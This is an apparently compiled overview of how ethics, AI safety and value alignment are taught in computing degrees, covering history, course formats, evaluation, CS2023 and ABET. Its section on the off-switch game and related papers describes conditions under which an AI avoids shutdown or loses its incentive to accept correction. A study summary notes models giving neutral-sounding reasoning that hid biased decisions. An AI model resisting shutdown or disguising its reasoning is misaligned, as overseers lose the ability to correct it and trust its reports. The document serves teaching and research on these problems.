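# Teaching safety, ethics and human values in computer science and AI degrees

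## What is being taught, and how it entered computing degrees

Computing ethics education teaches ethical and social questions to people learning to build computer systems. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered university courses in it since the late 1970s. Today it ranges from a short discussion in a theory lecture to a full-semester course, and a large share of its cases involve artificial intelligence. A newer, smaller group of courses teaches AI safety as a separate technical subject.

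Course titles don't reliably show which of these a student will learn. A class called "Responsible AI" may teach professional duties, a way of designing products, or methods for finding and repairing faults inside a trained model, and a student who learns one of these may know nothing about the others.

### Ethics, design and safety

AI ethics is the study of which uses and designs of AI are right, fair or just, and who is responsible for them. Most degrees teach it alongside an older professional ethics, which covers codes of conduct, the law, and engineers' duties to clients and the public. *Ethics in Computing Education* (Pasricha, 2023) cites a count of topics across 115 university courses on technology ethics. Law and policy appeared in 66 of them, privacy and surveillance in 61, philosophy in 61, and AI and algorithms in 55.

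Design for human values, a more practical subject, teaches students to find out whom a system will affect and to build those people's interests into it from the start. The best-known method is value sensitive design. A basic exercise is stakeholder analysis, in which students list the people a system affects directly or indirectly, what their interests are, and where those interests conflict.

AI safety is the study and prevention of harm from AI systems, ranging from unreliable outputs to loss of human control. This broad definition is close to the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend in *What Is AI Safety?* They show that people in the field often use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems, and so treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. A syllabus may use either definition.

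Value alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want or value, rather than a flawed proxy for it. Researchers usually count it as part of AI safety. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to this classification on engineering grounds. In her example, the makers of a self-driving car want it to move into the correct lane before a turn, and they also need it to do so without forcing other drivers to brake or swerve hard. The car could reach the correct lane every time and still break the safety requirement. She argues that work on alignment cannot replace work on safety, because a system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt somebody.

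The word "values" is also vague. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences, which in practice often means a person's choice between two outputs.

### One hiring model, three assignments

Suppose a company uses software to read job applications and choose whom to interview. What would a student do with this software under each kind of teaching?

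*Assignments that Blend Ethics and Technology* (Doore, Fiesler and colleagues, 2020) describes an ethics assignment for beginning programmers by Evan Peck of Bucknell University. Students receive each applicant as a list of course grades and have two hours to write and test a rule that accepts or ignores applicants. According to the assignment's web page, *ethical hiring*, they begin without any ethical framing. The instructor afterwards describes the people behind the lists: one who went through a personal trauma one semester, one whose record contains an error, and two whose grades moved in opposite directions. A rule that uses averages may not distinguish between the last two. The class then discusses what a fair rule would look like and how people may be harmed for the sake of efficiency.

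A workshop at Vanderbilt University came closer to design. Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Probing the Biases and Ethics of Machine Learning* describes how a visiting ethicist and the course's professor gave machine learning students the case of an Amazon recruiting tool that discriminated against women (Amazon says it never used the tool). A worksheet divided the work of building such a tool into six stages, from defining the objective to choosing performance metrics, and small groups looked for how bias could enter at each stage and how to reduce it. One group proposed showing recruiters more than a single hire-or-reject number. A full course on designing for values would start earlier, with a stakeholder analysis. Recruiters want a short list quickly, rejected applicants want a reason, and the firm's lawyers may prefer not to give one.

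In the technical safety version, a student could try to reproduce *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), which had language models of the time screen résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. In earlier, simpler tests, an instruction not to discriminate had removed the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks kept the instruction but added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over White and female over male candidates. Reading the models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, because it contained neutral-sounding justifications for the biased decisions.

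Their repair changes the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. They averaged the activations for inputs about each of two groups and subtracted one average from the other, which gives a direction in the model's internal space that tracks race or gender. Then, while the model ran, they shifted its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. The gaps typically fell below 1% and always below 2.5%, with little loss of general ability in most of the models.

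Peck's assignment requires loops and lists, while the repair requires linear algebra and access to a model's internals. The repair also leaves open whether a firm should let software screen people at all. The choice of target connects the two assignments. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, observes that anyone who deploys such a system asserts that hiring reduces to classification, and that this reduction keeps only what is captured by the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors in training. If that formula rewards resemblance to people the firm hired before, the model learns to use that resemblance as a stand-in for "good at the job". An ethics teacher would rightly call this a question of justice, and a safety teacher would rightly call it misalignment.

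AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together, though. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by their keywords and found that 83% of co-author links were within one group. University teachers come largely from these two groups, so their courses probably show some of the same split.

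### Whole courses and single sessions

A stand-alone course is devoted entirely to ethics, societal impact or safety. An embedded module places one or a few ethics sessions inside a technical course, as the Vanderbilt workshop did. A semester-long course leaves time for reading, essays and reconsidering first opinions, but if it is optional, it reaches mainly students who were already interested. A module in a compulsory programming class reaches every student, but only for about an hour.

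Dougherty reports that effective modules usually take a single class session and sometimes less. One suggested example is fifteen minutes on Rice's theorem, which shows that no program can settle every question of a given kind about what other programs will do. Students could use the theorem to test companies' promises to verify how AI systems behave. This example suits a short module well, but the activation-editing method would probably need more time.

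A university can get both depth and reach by making a stand-alone course compulsory, and a minority do. Dougherty cites a review of 250 programmes in which 33% required a stand-alone computing ethics course. A separate study of 100 American bachelor's programmes, which also counted embedded teaching, found that 55% required some ethics. Because the samples differ, subtracting one figure from the other would not give the share that relies on embedded modules.

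Supporters of modules also argue, as Pasricha reports, that a separate course gives students the impression that ethics is a specialised task and someone else's responsibility. Fiesler, Muzny and colleagues argue in *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* that teaching ethics inside a technical class shows students that it is part of technical practice. This is plausible, but students could equally see a single session from a visiting philosopher as an interruption. The format also does not determine how teachers use the time. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) cites research that found current ethics teaching focused on compliance, as if each problem had a single correct answer.

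### From the first courses to the scandals of the 2010s

Most of these arguments are older than modern AI. *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (Bynum, 2000) traces the field to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, whose 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* set out its main questions but had almost no followers for fifteen years. Computer crime and government databases revived interest in the subject. In 1973 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, adopted a code of ethics.

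Teaching began soon after. In 1976 Walter Maner, who was teaching medical ethics, noticed that cases often raised new considerations when they involved a computer. He called the subject "computer ethics", developed a university course and in 1978 published a starter kit for other teachers. Bynum attended one of Maner's workshops and built his own course in 1979, so his history is partly a memoir. Deborah Johnson's *Computer Ethics*, the first major textbook, followed in 1985. Maner thought computers created wholly new moral problems, but Johnson thought they raised new versions of old ones.

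Official recognition came around 1990. The American accreditation board for computer science had included the social and ethical context of computing in its standards since 1987, according to *Computing Consequences* (Huff and Martin, 1995). Computing Curricula 1991, the joint degree recommendations of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, then made social, ethical and professional issues part of the core. It gave teachers little guidance and, according to *From Awareness to Action*, allotted these issues only 11 of 283 lecture hours, or about 4%.

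Huff and Martin were part of Project ImpactCS, which set out to fill the gap. In August 1994 the project gathered 25 philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists, who drafted five units of study. Their list of skills included identifying the stakeholders in a concrete situation and identifying the values embedded in a particular system. These two skills are now the core of what courses on designing for values teach. Batya Friedman, a member of the group, went on to develop value sensitive design. The next edition of the recommendations, in 2001, gave *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues* 16 core hours.

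There was still a shortage of teachers, because few computer scientists had studied ethics, let alone taught it. The DOLCE project (Developing On/Off-line Computer Ethics), funded by the US National Science Foundation, ran summer workshops for them in 2000, 2001 and 2002. *Preparing to Teach Computer Ethics* (Moskal, King and colleagues, 2003) reports that 63 faculty members presented or attended. The 2002 participants read Johnson's textbook beforehand, then spent five days in Colorado on ethical theory, privacy, case discussions and grading essays. Each also taught the others a fifteen-minute practice lesson.

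Demand rose again in the later 2010s, after public failures of automated decision systems and a series of data scandals. In February 2018, *Tech's ethical dark side*, a New York Times story reprinted in Business Standard, described a new joint course at Harvard and MIT on the ethics and regulation of AI and another new ethics course at the University of Texas at Austin. A month later, news broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. By January 2019, many institutions were "hurriedly launching new courses", according to Vardi's *Are We Having an Ethical Crisis in Computing?* Others preferred to spread modules across the degree. One reason, according to Dougherty, was a growing recognition that what students learned in stand-alone courses did not reliably carry over into their technical work.

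### What would show that the teaching works

Showing that learning carries over into work requires evidence of conduct, but researchers mostly measure other things. After the hiring workshop, for example, students may report that they enjoyed it, which is evidence of satisfaction. They may also report that they now feel able to spot bias in a model. Researchers often collect such self-reports as a score for self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do something. An examiner could test skill by giving students an unfamiliar model and seeing whether they find the fault. Conduct is what they do two years later, when a manager wants a model in use by Friday. Students who gain confidence may still lack skill, and those who have the skill may keep quiet at work. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of computer science students' job searches, points out that efforts to expand ethics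 teaching assume that more of it will produce more ethical practitioners.

Moskal and colleagues used several measures to evaluate DOLCE. Ten of the 14 faculty members who filled in the workshop questionnaire said that their understanding of computer ethics had increased significantly. Their students later ranked ten computing courses by importance, before and after being taught, and ethics rose from an average position of 6.02 to 5.18. Students also said which reasons would sway them if they suspected a flaw in the test data for a truck's brakes. These answers were self-reports about an imagined case, so they did not measure conduct. On a 25-question multiple-choice test, 46 students went from 12.28 correct answers to 16.63. This is the firmest of the results, but the project team had written the test to match the textbook, so it measured knowledge of the material more than skill in using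 it.

The course probably accounts for much of the gain of four answers, but a before-and-after comparison of the same students cannot establish that. *One-Group Designs*, a chapter on research methods, lists the usual rival explanations. Something else may have happened in the meantime, such as a software failure in the news. The students were a term older and had taken other classes. They had also seen the questions before, and taking a test once can change how people answer it the second time. These influences are more likely to affect attitude scores than knowledge scores, because many students could come to care more about ethics after seeing bad news about Facebook, but few would learn the contents of an ethics textbook without studying it.

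A comparison group accounts for these explanations because its members take the same tests over the same weeks without the teaching. *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review of depression studies in which patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% before treatment. A clinic without a waiting list for comparison would have credited that improvement to its therapy.

The groups being compared must also be alike at the start. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) found an association between computing ethics education and students' critical consciousness, roughly their awareness of injustice and readiness to act on it. Where ethics courses are optional, such an association may arise because students who already cared chose to take them.

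## The proposal to make value alignment part of AI itself

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed making value alignment part of the definition of AI. He compares AI to civil engineering, where nobody treats building bridges that stay up as a special branch of bridge-building. If alignment has the same relation to AI, it belongs in the core AI course, next to search and machine learning. Teaching it there would reach everyone who studies AI, including students who would never choose an ethics course. A separate ethics lecture would come too late, because students would already have learned to take a machine's objective as given.

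Russell is well placed to change what students learn because he and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Stuart Russell*, the book is the standard text in AI and was used at over 1,375 universities in 119 countries around 2019.

### How the textbook changed

In the traditional account of AI, which Russell calls the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. The designer supplies the objective as a goal, a cost function to minimise or a reward to maximise, and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. The model suits a chess program because the rules of chess define winning. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Russell credits the model with much success but expects it to become untenable in real-world use, because people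 cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, repeat an example from the textbook's 2010 edition. A robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, and that can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The designers can easily fix this by rewarding a clean floor instead. The right instructions are harder to find for a car on a public road. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020), the researcher Dorsa Sadigh describes getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind, because their programmers had told them to avoid moving objects.

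Mistakes like these matter more when people cannot step in. In a 1960 passage that Russell quotes in his lecture slides, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. A capable machine could also have a reason to prevent interference, even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

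Russell raised the general worry long before he proposed a remedy. He explains in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that the textbook's first edition had a section called "What if we do succeed?" because people in AI weren't thinking much about that question. A reader commenting in the online discussion *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* notes that the third edition (2009) already discussed "friendly AI" and machines that improve their own design. These passages warned of risks, but the methods in the rest of the book still assumed a known objective.

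From 2014 Russell argued for changing the methods too. His essay *Of Myths and Moonshine*, published that year on the website Edge, proposed that the field aim for intelligence "provably aligned" with human values. He told Quanta Magazine that the phrase was deliberately provocative, since proof and human values seem incompatible. He hoped to prove the more modest claim that a machine with the basics of human values right cannot be very harmful, even if it misses some details. He called for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" in a 2015 lecture, whose abstract appears in Krakovna (2015), *Stuart Russell on the long term future of AI*. Russell (2017) answered the charge that such talk is anti-technology by asking, in conference slides, whether fusion researchers are Luddites when they point out the need for containment.

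His 2019 book *Human Compatible* set out the replacement as three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour.

The fourth edition of the textbook, published in 2020, made this part of its account of AI itself. According to its preface, earlier editions defined the goal of AI as building systems that maximise expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), with human designers supplying the objective. The new edition no longer assumes that the objective is fixed and known to the system, which may have to learn what people want and act sensibly while it is still unsure. The opening chapter calls the earlier approach the standard model and says it is probably the wrong one in the long run. For example, a self-driving car with safety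 as a strict goal would never leave the garage.

The rest of the book changed less. Most of its chapters on search, planning and reinforcement learning still cover methods for achieving an objective that somebody has already chosen, and the new mathematics takes up a few short sections. A teacher could skip those sections and still give a normal first course in AI.

### Assistance games

The main new idea is the assistance game, which researchers first called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) outlines it as a game between a human and a robot. The human knows what is valuable and usually acts accordingly. The robot doesn't know, but it receives the same payoff, so it does well only if the human does.

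The older name, inverse reinforcement learning, refers to a way of inferring what people value from their behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a score and searches for behaviour that raises it. In the inverse method, the program observes a person's behaviour and works out what score the person seems to be maximising. In Russell's example, a household robot sees its owner get up, grind some brown beans in a noisy machine and then look happy. The robot should conclude that she values coffee in the morning and make her some, rather than drink coffee itself.

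In an assistance game, the person also knows the robot is learning from her, which can change what she does. *Human Compatible* shows this with a game about paperclips and staples. Harriet values a paperclip at somewhere between $0 and $1, and a staple at $1 minus that amount. Her robot, Robbie, treats every value in that range as equally likely. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Robbie sees her choice, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

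Suppose a paperclip is worth 45 cents to Harriet and a staple 55 cents. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.10, rather than one of each, worth $1. But Robbie would read two staples as a sign that she strongly prefers staples, and would make 90 more, worth $49.50 to her. If she makes one of each, he makes 50 of each, worth $50. She does better by making one of each, for a total of $51 rather than $50.60. She gives up 10 cents on her own work to show Robbie that she has no strong preference. Making two staples is better for her only if a paperclip is worth less than about 44.6 cents to her.

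Students can check all of this with simple algebra. The result, which the standard model cannot produce, is that a person teaches a machine and the machine interprets her actions as teaching. Russell adds that in the best solutions to such games, the robot also has an incentive to ask questions before it acts.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a smaller game to work out when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or presses the off switch.

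For example, a software assistant might be about to book its user a non-refundable trip. Given its information about her, there is a 70% chance the trip is worth +10 to her and a 30% chance it is worth −10. She knows which value is correct. Switching the assistant off is worth 0.

| The assistant's choice | If the trip is good (70%) | If the trip is bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
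| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a user who never errs | +10 | 0 | 7 |
| Defer to a user who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −10e | 7 − 10e |

Deferring to a user who never errs is worth 3 more than booking at once, because she prevents a 30% chance of losing 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. They compare this with the decision-theory theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Here the free information is the user's choice, from which the assistant learns whether the trip is a good one.

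A shutdown unrelated to the trip's quality gives no such information. If lightning stopped the assistant half the time, waiting would be worth 2 (half of 4), so the assistant would do better to book at once.

Students in standard courses on sequential decisions learn that a machine unsure of its reward can use the average reward and behave exactly the same. Here the average is +4, so an assistant using this shortcut would book the trip without asking. This result also shows that the shortcut works only if the machine cannot learn more about its reward, and a person with an off switch gives it a way to learn.

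People make mistakes, so suppose the user blocks a good trip with probability e and allows a bad one with the same probability. Deferring is then worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e, or 7 − 10e. If she errs one time in ten, deferring is worth 6 and is still best, but if she errs four times in ten, it is worth 3 and the assistant does better by booking. The two options are equal when e is 0.3.

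That threshold equals the chance that the trip is bad. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the assistant should defer only if the user is wrong less often than it would be by going ahead. An assistant that was 99% sure the trip was good would defer only to a user who erred less than once in a hundred decisions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The same rule is riskier when the machine is sure but wrong. As a machine learns more about what people want, it has less reason to accept correction, and the model then depends on the machine having learned correctly.

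### What the game assumes

The calculation above used one error rate for every decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their model, the probability that a person allows an action worth U to her is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more error-prone person. If β is 5, the user makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when the stakes are 10 and 45% of the time when they are 1. The assistant should therefore ask the user about the trip but make decisions one-tenth as important without asking, which is roughly what most people would want.

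That formula is only one guess about how people err. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes both the formula and the bell-shaped beliefs that the original paper gave the robot as typically unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

The user in the game also knows exactly what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and lets the robot know things that the user does not. Then even a robot helping a perfectly rational user sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown, because she can decide sensibly based on what she sees and still be wrong. This limit is serious because the systems people most want to be able to switch off may well know more than their users.

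Another assumption is that the designers have already built a machine whose payoff is the person's payoff, with sensible starting probabilities. Ryan Carey's 2018 paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* describes how programming errors in the machine's model of rewards can remove its incentive to accept shutdown. In the trip example, suppose the assistant is 99% sure that the trip is good when it should be 70% sure, and the user errs one time in ten. The assistant books at once, for an average payoff of 4, when asking her would have given an average of 6.

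The game also has only one person and one decision, and asking the person has no downside. A user who had to approve 300 bookings a day would probably stop reading them.

All this suits an introductory course because it needs only probabilities and expected values, but it does not teach students how to build such an assistant. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings, which is one way of learning an objective, although the training then usually maximises the learned score. A student who had worked through the off-switch game could at least explain that this leaves out the machine's uncertainty about what people want.

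### Proposals for research and teaching, 2015 to 2017

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, first published in 2015, brought similar ideas to the wider field. Russell and his co-authors drafted it with input from attendees of a conference that year, and over 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. The paper observes that AI research had focused largely on techniques that are neutral about purpose, and calls work on the benefits to society a significant expansion of the field.

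Its section on computer science covers verification, validity, security and control. For verification, an engineer might ask "Did I build the system right?" and for validity, "Did I build the right system?" Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control concerns whether people can still fix a system after it has started running. The vacuum cleaner passes verification because it does exactly what its specification requires, but it fails validity. Russell and colleagues point out that no proof can rule out such a failure, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the specification against.

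The document is a research agenda, though these headings would make a reasonable outline for a course. In October 2016, the White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* urged academic institutions to make privacy, ethics, security and safety an integral part of their curricula in AI, machine learning and computer science, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

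The report treated superhuman machines as a less urgent concern than Russell did. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) quotes its view that concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The report did support research on longer-term capabilities, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies risks from advanced AI, welcomed in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). So a university could follow the recommendation on curricula and still consider Russell's longer-term worries premature.

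Two papers from 2017 said more about what teachers might do. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) agree with Russell that engineers cannot add ethics to a system after building it, but their remedy is to teach ethical theory. Students learn to ask what their duty is (deontology), what would produce the greatest good (utilitarianism) and what sort of person they should be (virtue ethics), and apply these questions to case studies. In one case study, on the film *Robot & Frank*, students consider how a care robot's tasks fit with its other responsibilities. Burton and colleagues want students to be able to describe a situation in ethical terms before they judge it, and don't want teachers to pick a winning theory.

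Joshua Eckroth of Stetson University stayed closer to the ordinary syllabus. In his contribution to *Blue Sky Ideas in Artificial Intelligence Education* (2017), he looked for the ethical side of five standard AI topics. A* search, for instance, guarantees the shortest path only if it never overestimates the remaining distance. A company might sell a product as "A*" without meeting that condition, exposing its customers to a risk that nobody had measured. The example takes a few minutes to teach and requires no philosophy, although it is more about honest engineering than human values.

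### The objection that values are not a quantity

Burton and colleagues also give a reason to be wary of Russell's approach. Computer scientists use "utility" to represent what is good for a person and the sum of utilities to represent what is good for society, often without considering alternatives. American students, they say, tend to be utilitarians by default. These students can agree to seek the greatest good for the greatest number without agreeing on what is good, and they may take too narrow a view of who is affected. An assistance game could strengthen both habits, because it starts with a number for the value of each outcome and a person whose valuation counts.

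Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, makes the political version of this objection. People have never agreed on one conception of the good life, he writes, so aligning machines with human values raises the question of whose values. Russell replies that nobody he knows in alignment expects to put a single set of values into machines. He uses "value" as economists do, to mean how desirable something is to somebody, "from pizza to paradise". He would have machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences, billions of them if necessary, and remain uncertain about all of them. When preferences conflict, he says, somebody has to make a trade-off, whether the decision belongs to an AI system, the United Nations or Microsoft.

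In 2015 he told Quanta Magazine, "I think we will have to build in these value functions." By 2019 his wording had changed, and he called putting in values exactly the mistake to avoid, because getting them right is so difficult.

The reply answers the charge that alignment researchers want to install their own morality, though it does less to answer Burton and colleagues. Russell's example of how a machine could respect many value systems at once is a simple AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, but adding up utilities is itself a contested moral theory. He also says that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins every time. Maximising the sum doesn't guarantee that, since enough believers with strong enough preferences could outweigh one life. Russell presents the right to life as an upper limit on how much weight such beliefs can have, and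 that limit has to come from outside the sum.

The hiring software from the earlier assignments has the same difficulty. A rejection might be scored as a gain of 2 for the recruiter and a loss of 10 for the applicant, but no measurement puts the recruiter's saved afternoon and the applicant's lost job on one scale. Also, only the firm can switch the software off, which a student could fail to notice even after solving the off-switch game correctly.

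This is a good reason for teachers to discuss where the numbers come from when they teach the game, but a weak reason to leave the game out. Students in a traditional AI course already spend months optimising objectives that somebody else chose, usually without hearing that those objectives might be wrong.

### Whether introductory courses teach it

There is little evidence about actual teaching. Russell taught Berkeley's introductory AI course, CS 188, with Dawn Song in spring 2021. His slides for the final lecture, *The Future of AI*, include Alan Turing's prediction that machines would at some stage take control. The final lecture is an odd place for an idea meant to define the subject, though earlier lectures may also have covered some of it.

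*Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (November 2024), a set of class slides from Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana, discusses whether long-term risks from superintelligent AI should concern us. In another course there, Zhang, Lee and colleagues presented a 2022 paper by Russell to their class, also under the title *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. These examples show that Russell's argument has reached some undergraduates, at least as a topic for discussion. They don't show students solving assistance games or establish what introductory courses taught in 2025 and 2026.

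Air Mail's August 2026 profile *The View from Here* says of Russell's call for a change of approach that "No one much listened." This is a journalist's judgment of the whole field, and courses may have changed more than companies have. The number of universities that use the textbook doesn't show whether courses have changed, because instructors choose which sections to teach. Recent problem sets and exams would be better evidence, since they show what students had to work out.

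## What curriculum guidelines and accreditation require

Professional societies and accreditors try to influence the whole degree, whereas a new edition of a textbook changes a course only if the instructor assigns the new parts. The societies publish curriculum guidelines that recommend what a computing degree should contain, but a department may ignore them. Accreditation is certification by an outside body that a degree meets set requirements, so a department that wants it has to produce evidence that its degree meets them.

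The main guidelines are *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, known as CS2023 (Kumar, Raj and colleagues, 2024). ACM and the IEEE Computer Society wrote them with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which took part for the first time. CS2023 divides the subject into 17 areas and recommends 270 core hours of instruction, roughly six courses of 45 lecture hours each, to cover what every graduate must know. Most areas also have additional hours for programmes that choose to teach them in depth.

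### Eighteen hours on society and ethics

One of the 17 areas is called Society, Ethics, and the Profession. The final report from ACM (2024) gives it 18 core hours and 14 additional hours, divided as follows.

| Unit | Core hours | Additional hours | Examples of core topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social context | 3 | 2 | Facial recognition and policing software, human oversight |
| Methods for ethical analysis | 2 | 1 | Ethical theories, faulty arguments |
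| Professional ethics | 2 | 2 | Codes of conduct, liability, whether to build a product at all |
| Privacy and civil liberties | 2 | 1 | Mass data collection, anonymity |
| Communication | 2 | 1 | Technical writing, teamwork |
| Security policy, law and crime | 2 | 1 | Fraud, malware, attacks on power grids |
| Diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility | 2 | 2 | Accessible design, the make-up of development teams |
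| Intellectual property | 1 | 1 | Software licences, plagiarism |
| Sustainability | 1 | 1 | Carbon footprints, electronic waste |
| History | 1 | 1 | How past computing shapes the present |
| Economies of computing | 0 | 1 | None |

The first three units are the closest to ethics in the ordinary sense and together have seven core hours. Much of the rest is useful professional knowledge, such as how to choose a software licence. Stakeholder analysis and whistleblowing are among the additional, non-core topics, so a graduate could complete every core hour without learning to do a stakeholder analysis. The core does include ways to recognise and report a design that may break the law or a professional code.

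According to ACM, the area's hours have doubled since the 2013 edition, from 16 to 32, but the recommended minimum for every student has risen only from about 15 hours to 18. In 2013 all 16 hours were core, with 11 to be taught in full and the other 5 to at least 80%. In CS2023 only 18 of the 32 are core. The minimum in the 2001 edition was already 16 hours.

The committee that wrote this part wants the hours spread across the degree, starting in the first year. It calls teaching ethics only in one stand-alone course "a last resort". Amruth Kumar, who co-chaired the whole project, says in IT Brew's *Why Prof Amruth Kumar wants to make ethics unavoidable in computer science* (2024) that a class on databases, for example, should also discuss the privacy and security of the data.

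The committee makes one exception for methods of ethical analysis, which it says do not fit easily inside a technical course. Nobody expects students to write a proof by induction before they have taken discrete mathematics, yet teachers often expect them to analyse an ethical problem with no training in moral philosophy. The comparison is fair, and it is also a criticism of the guidelines themselves, which give 55 core hours to mathematics and statistics and 2 to methods for ethical analysis.

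### The AI hours, and where alignment would go

Artificial intelligence gets 12 of the 270 core hours (4.4%), compared with 18 for the area on society. Of those 12 hours, 4 go to machine learning, 2 to search, 2 to an introduction to the field, 1 to knowledge representation, and 3 to "applications and societal impact". Kumar and colleagues recommend using those last 3 hours to cover at least one real application, with its data problems and biases, and to give an overview of how image generators and language models work and fail. They also list six social topics: ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human autonomy and oversight, and sustainability. If a teacher divided the 3 hours evenly among the application, the overview and the social topics, and then gave each social topic equal time, each would get ten minutes.

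The machine learning hours also include some ethics, mainly bias and unintended consequences, which the guidelines recommend teaching through real cases. A suggested 38-hour introductory AI course includes 4 hours on applications and societal impact, spread throughout the term.

Neither the AI area nor the area on society in CS2023 mentions value alignment or AI safety. The area on society uses the word "safety" in general senses, such as users' physical and emotional safety or an engineer's responsibility for safe software. The 2001 guidelines set aside two core hours for the risks and liabilities of safety-critical systems in their section on *Social, Ethical, and Professional Issues*, but the area on society in CS2023 has no such unit.

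Some core topics come close to alignment. Students should learn what to do when a problem is "underspecified or ill-posed", and a teacher could use Russell's vacuum cleaner as an example. They also learn about goal-based and utility-based agents, which are the machines of Russell's standard model. Inverse reinforcement learning, the method behind assistance games, appears only as an optional topic near the end of a long list. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, sat on the committee for the AI area, so its members almost certainly knew about the textbook's new account of AI. They may have thought it too advanced to teach in 12 hours, although the off-switch game could be taught in one hour.

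The AI part of CS2023 is also ageing quickly. It was written when ChatGPT was about a year old, and it tells teachers to check for newer developments before using it. CS2023 received little formal outside review, with two reviews of the AI area and three of the area on society, although 182 educators also answered surveys on the core topics. On the project's website, ACM has agreed to consider a suggestion to increase the AI core hours in the next edition, but recent editions have come out about ten years apart.

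### How accreditors check for ethics

In the United States, ABET accredits computing degrees at universities that apply. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025), which apply to reviews in 2026–27, list five abilities that graduates must have. The fourth is to "recognize professional responsibilities and make informed judgments" in computing, based on legal and ethical principles.

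Other rules let an evaluator check whether a department meets this general requirement. The department must publish the outcome and design its curriculum so that students can reach it. It must also use a documented process to assess regularly how far students reach the outcome, and use the results to improve the degree. The curriculum must also cover the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society.

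Suppose a department asks 100 final-year students to write a memo advising a firm whether to use the hiring software. Instructors mark each memo on whether it identifies the people affected, applies a professional code and defends a decision. The department wants 70 satisfactory memos and gets 62. It adds a class on fairness to the machine learning course, and the next year 74 are satisfactory. The evaluators can then read the assignment, a sample of marked memos and the minutes of the meeting that approved the new class.

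Marked memos are evidence of skill as well as confidence, although students know they are being graded and might act differently at work. ABET also gives departments a good deal of freedom. It sets no pass mark or minimum hours for ethics, lets departments assess a sample of students, and allows indirect measures alongside direct ones. The criteria "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses", so a department could meet the requirement with a compulsory ethics course or a few assignments in other classes.

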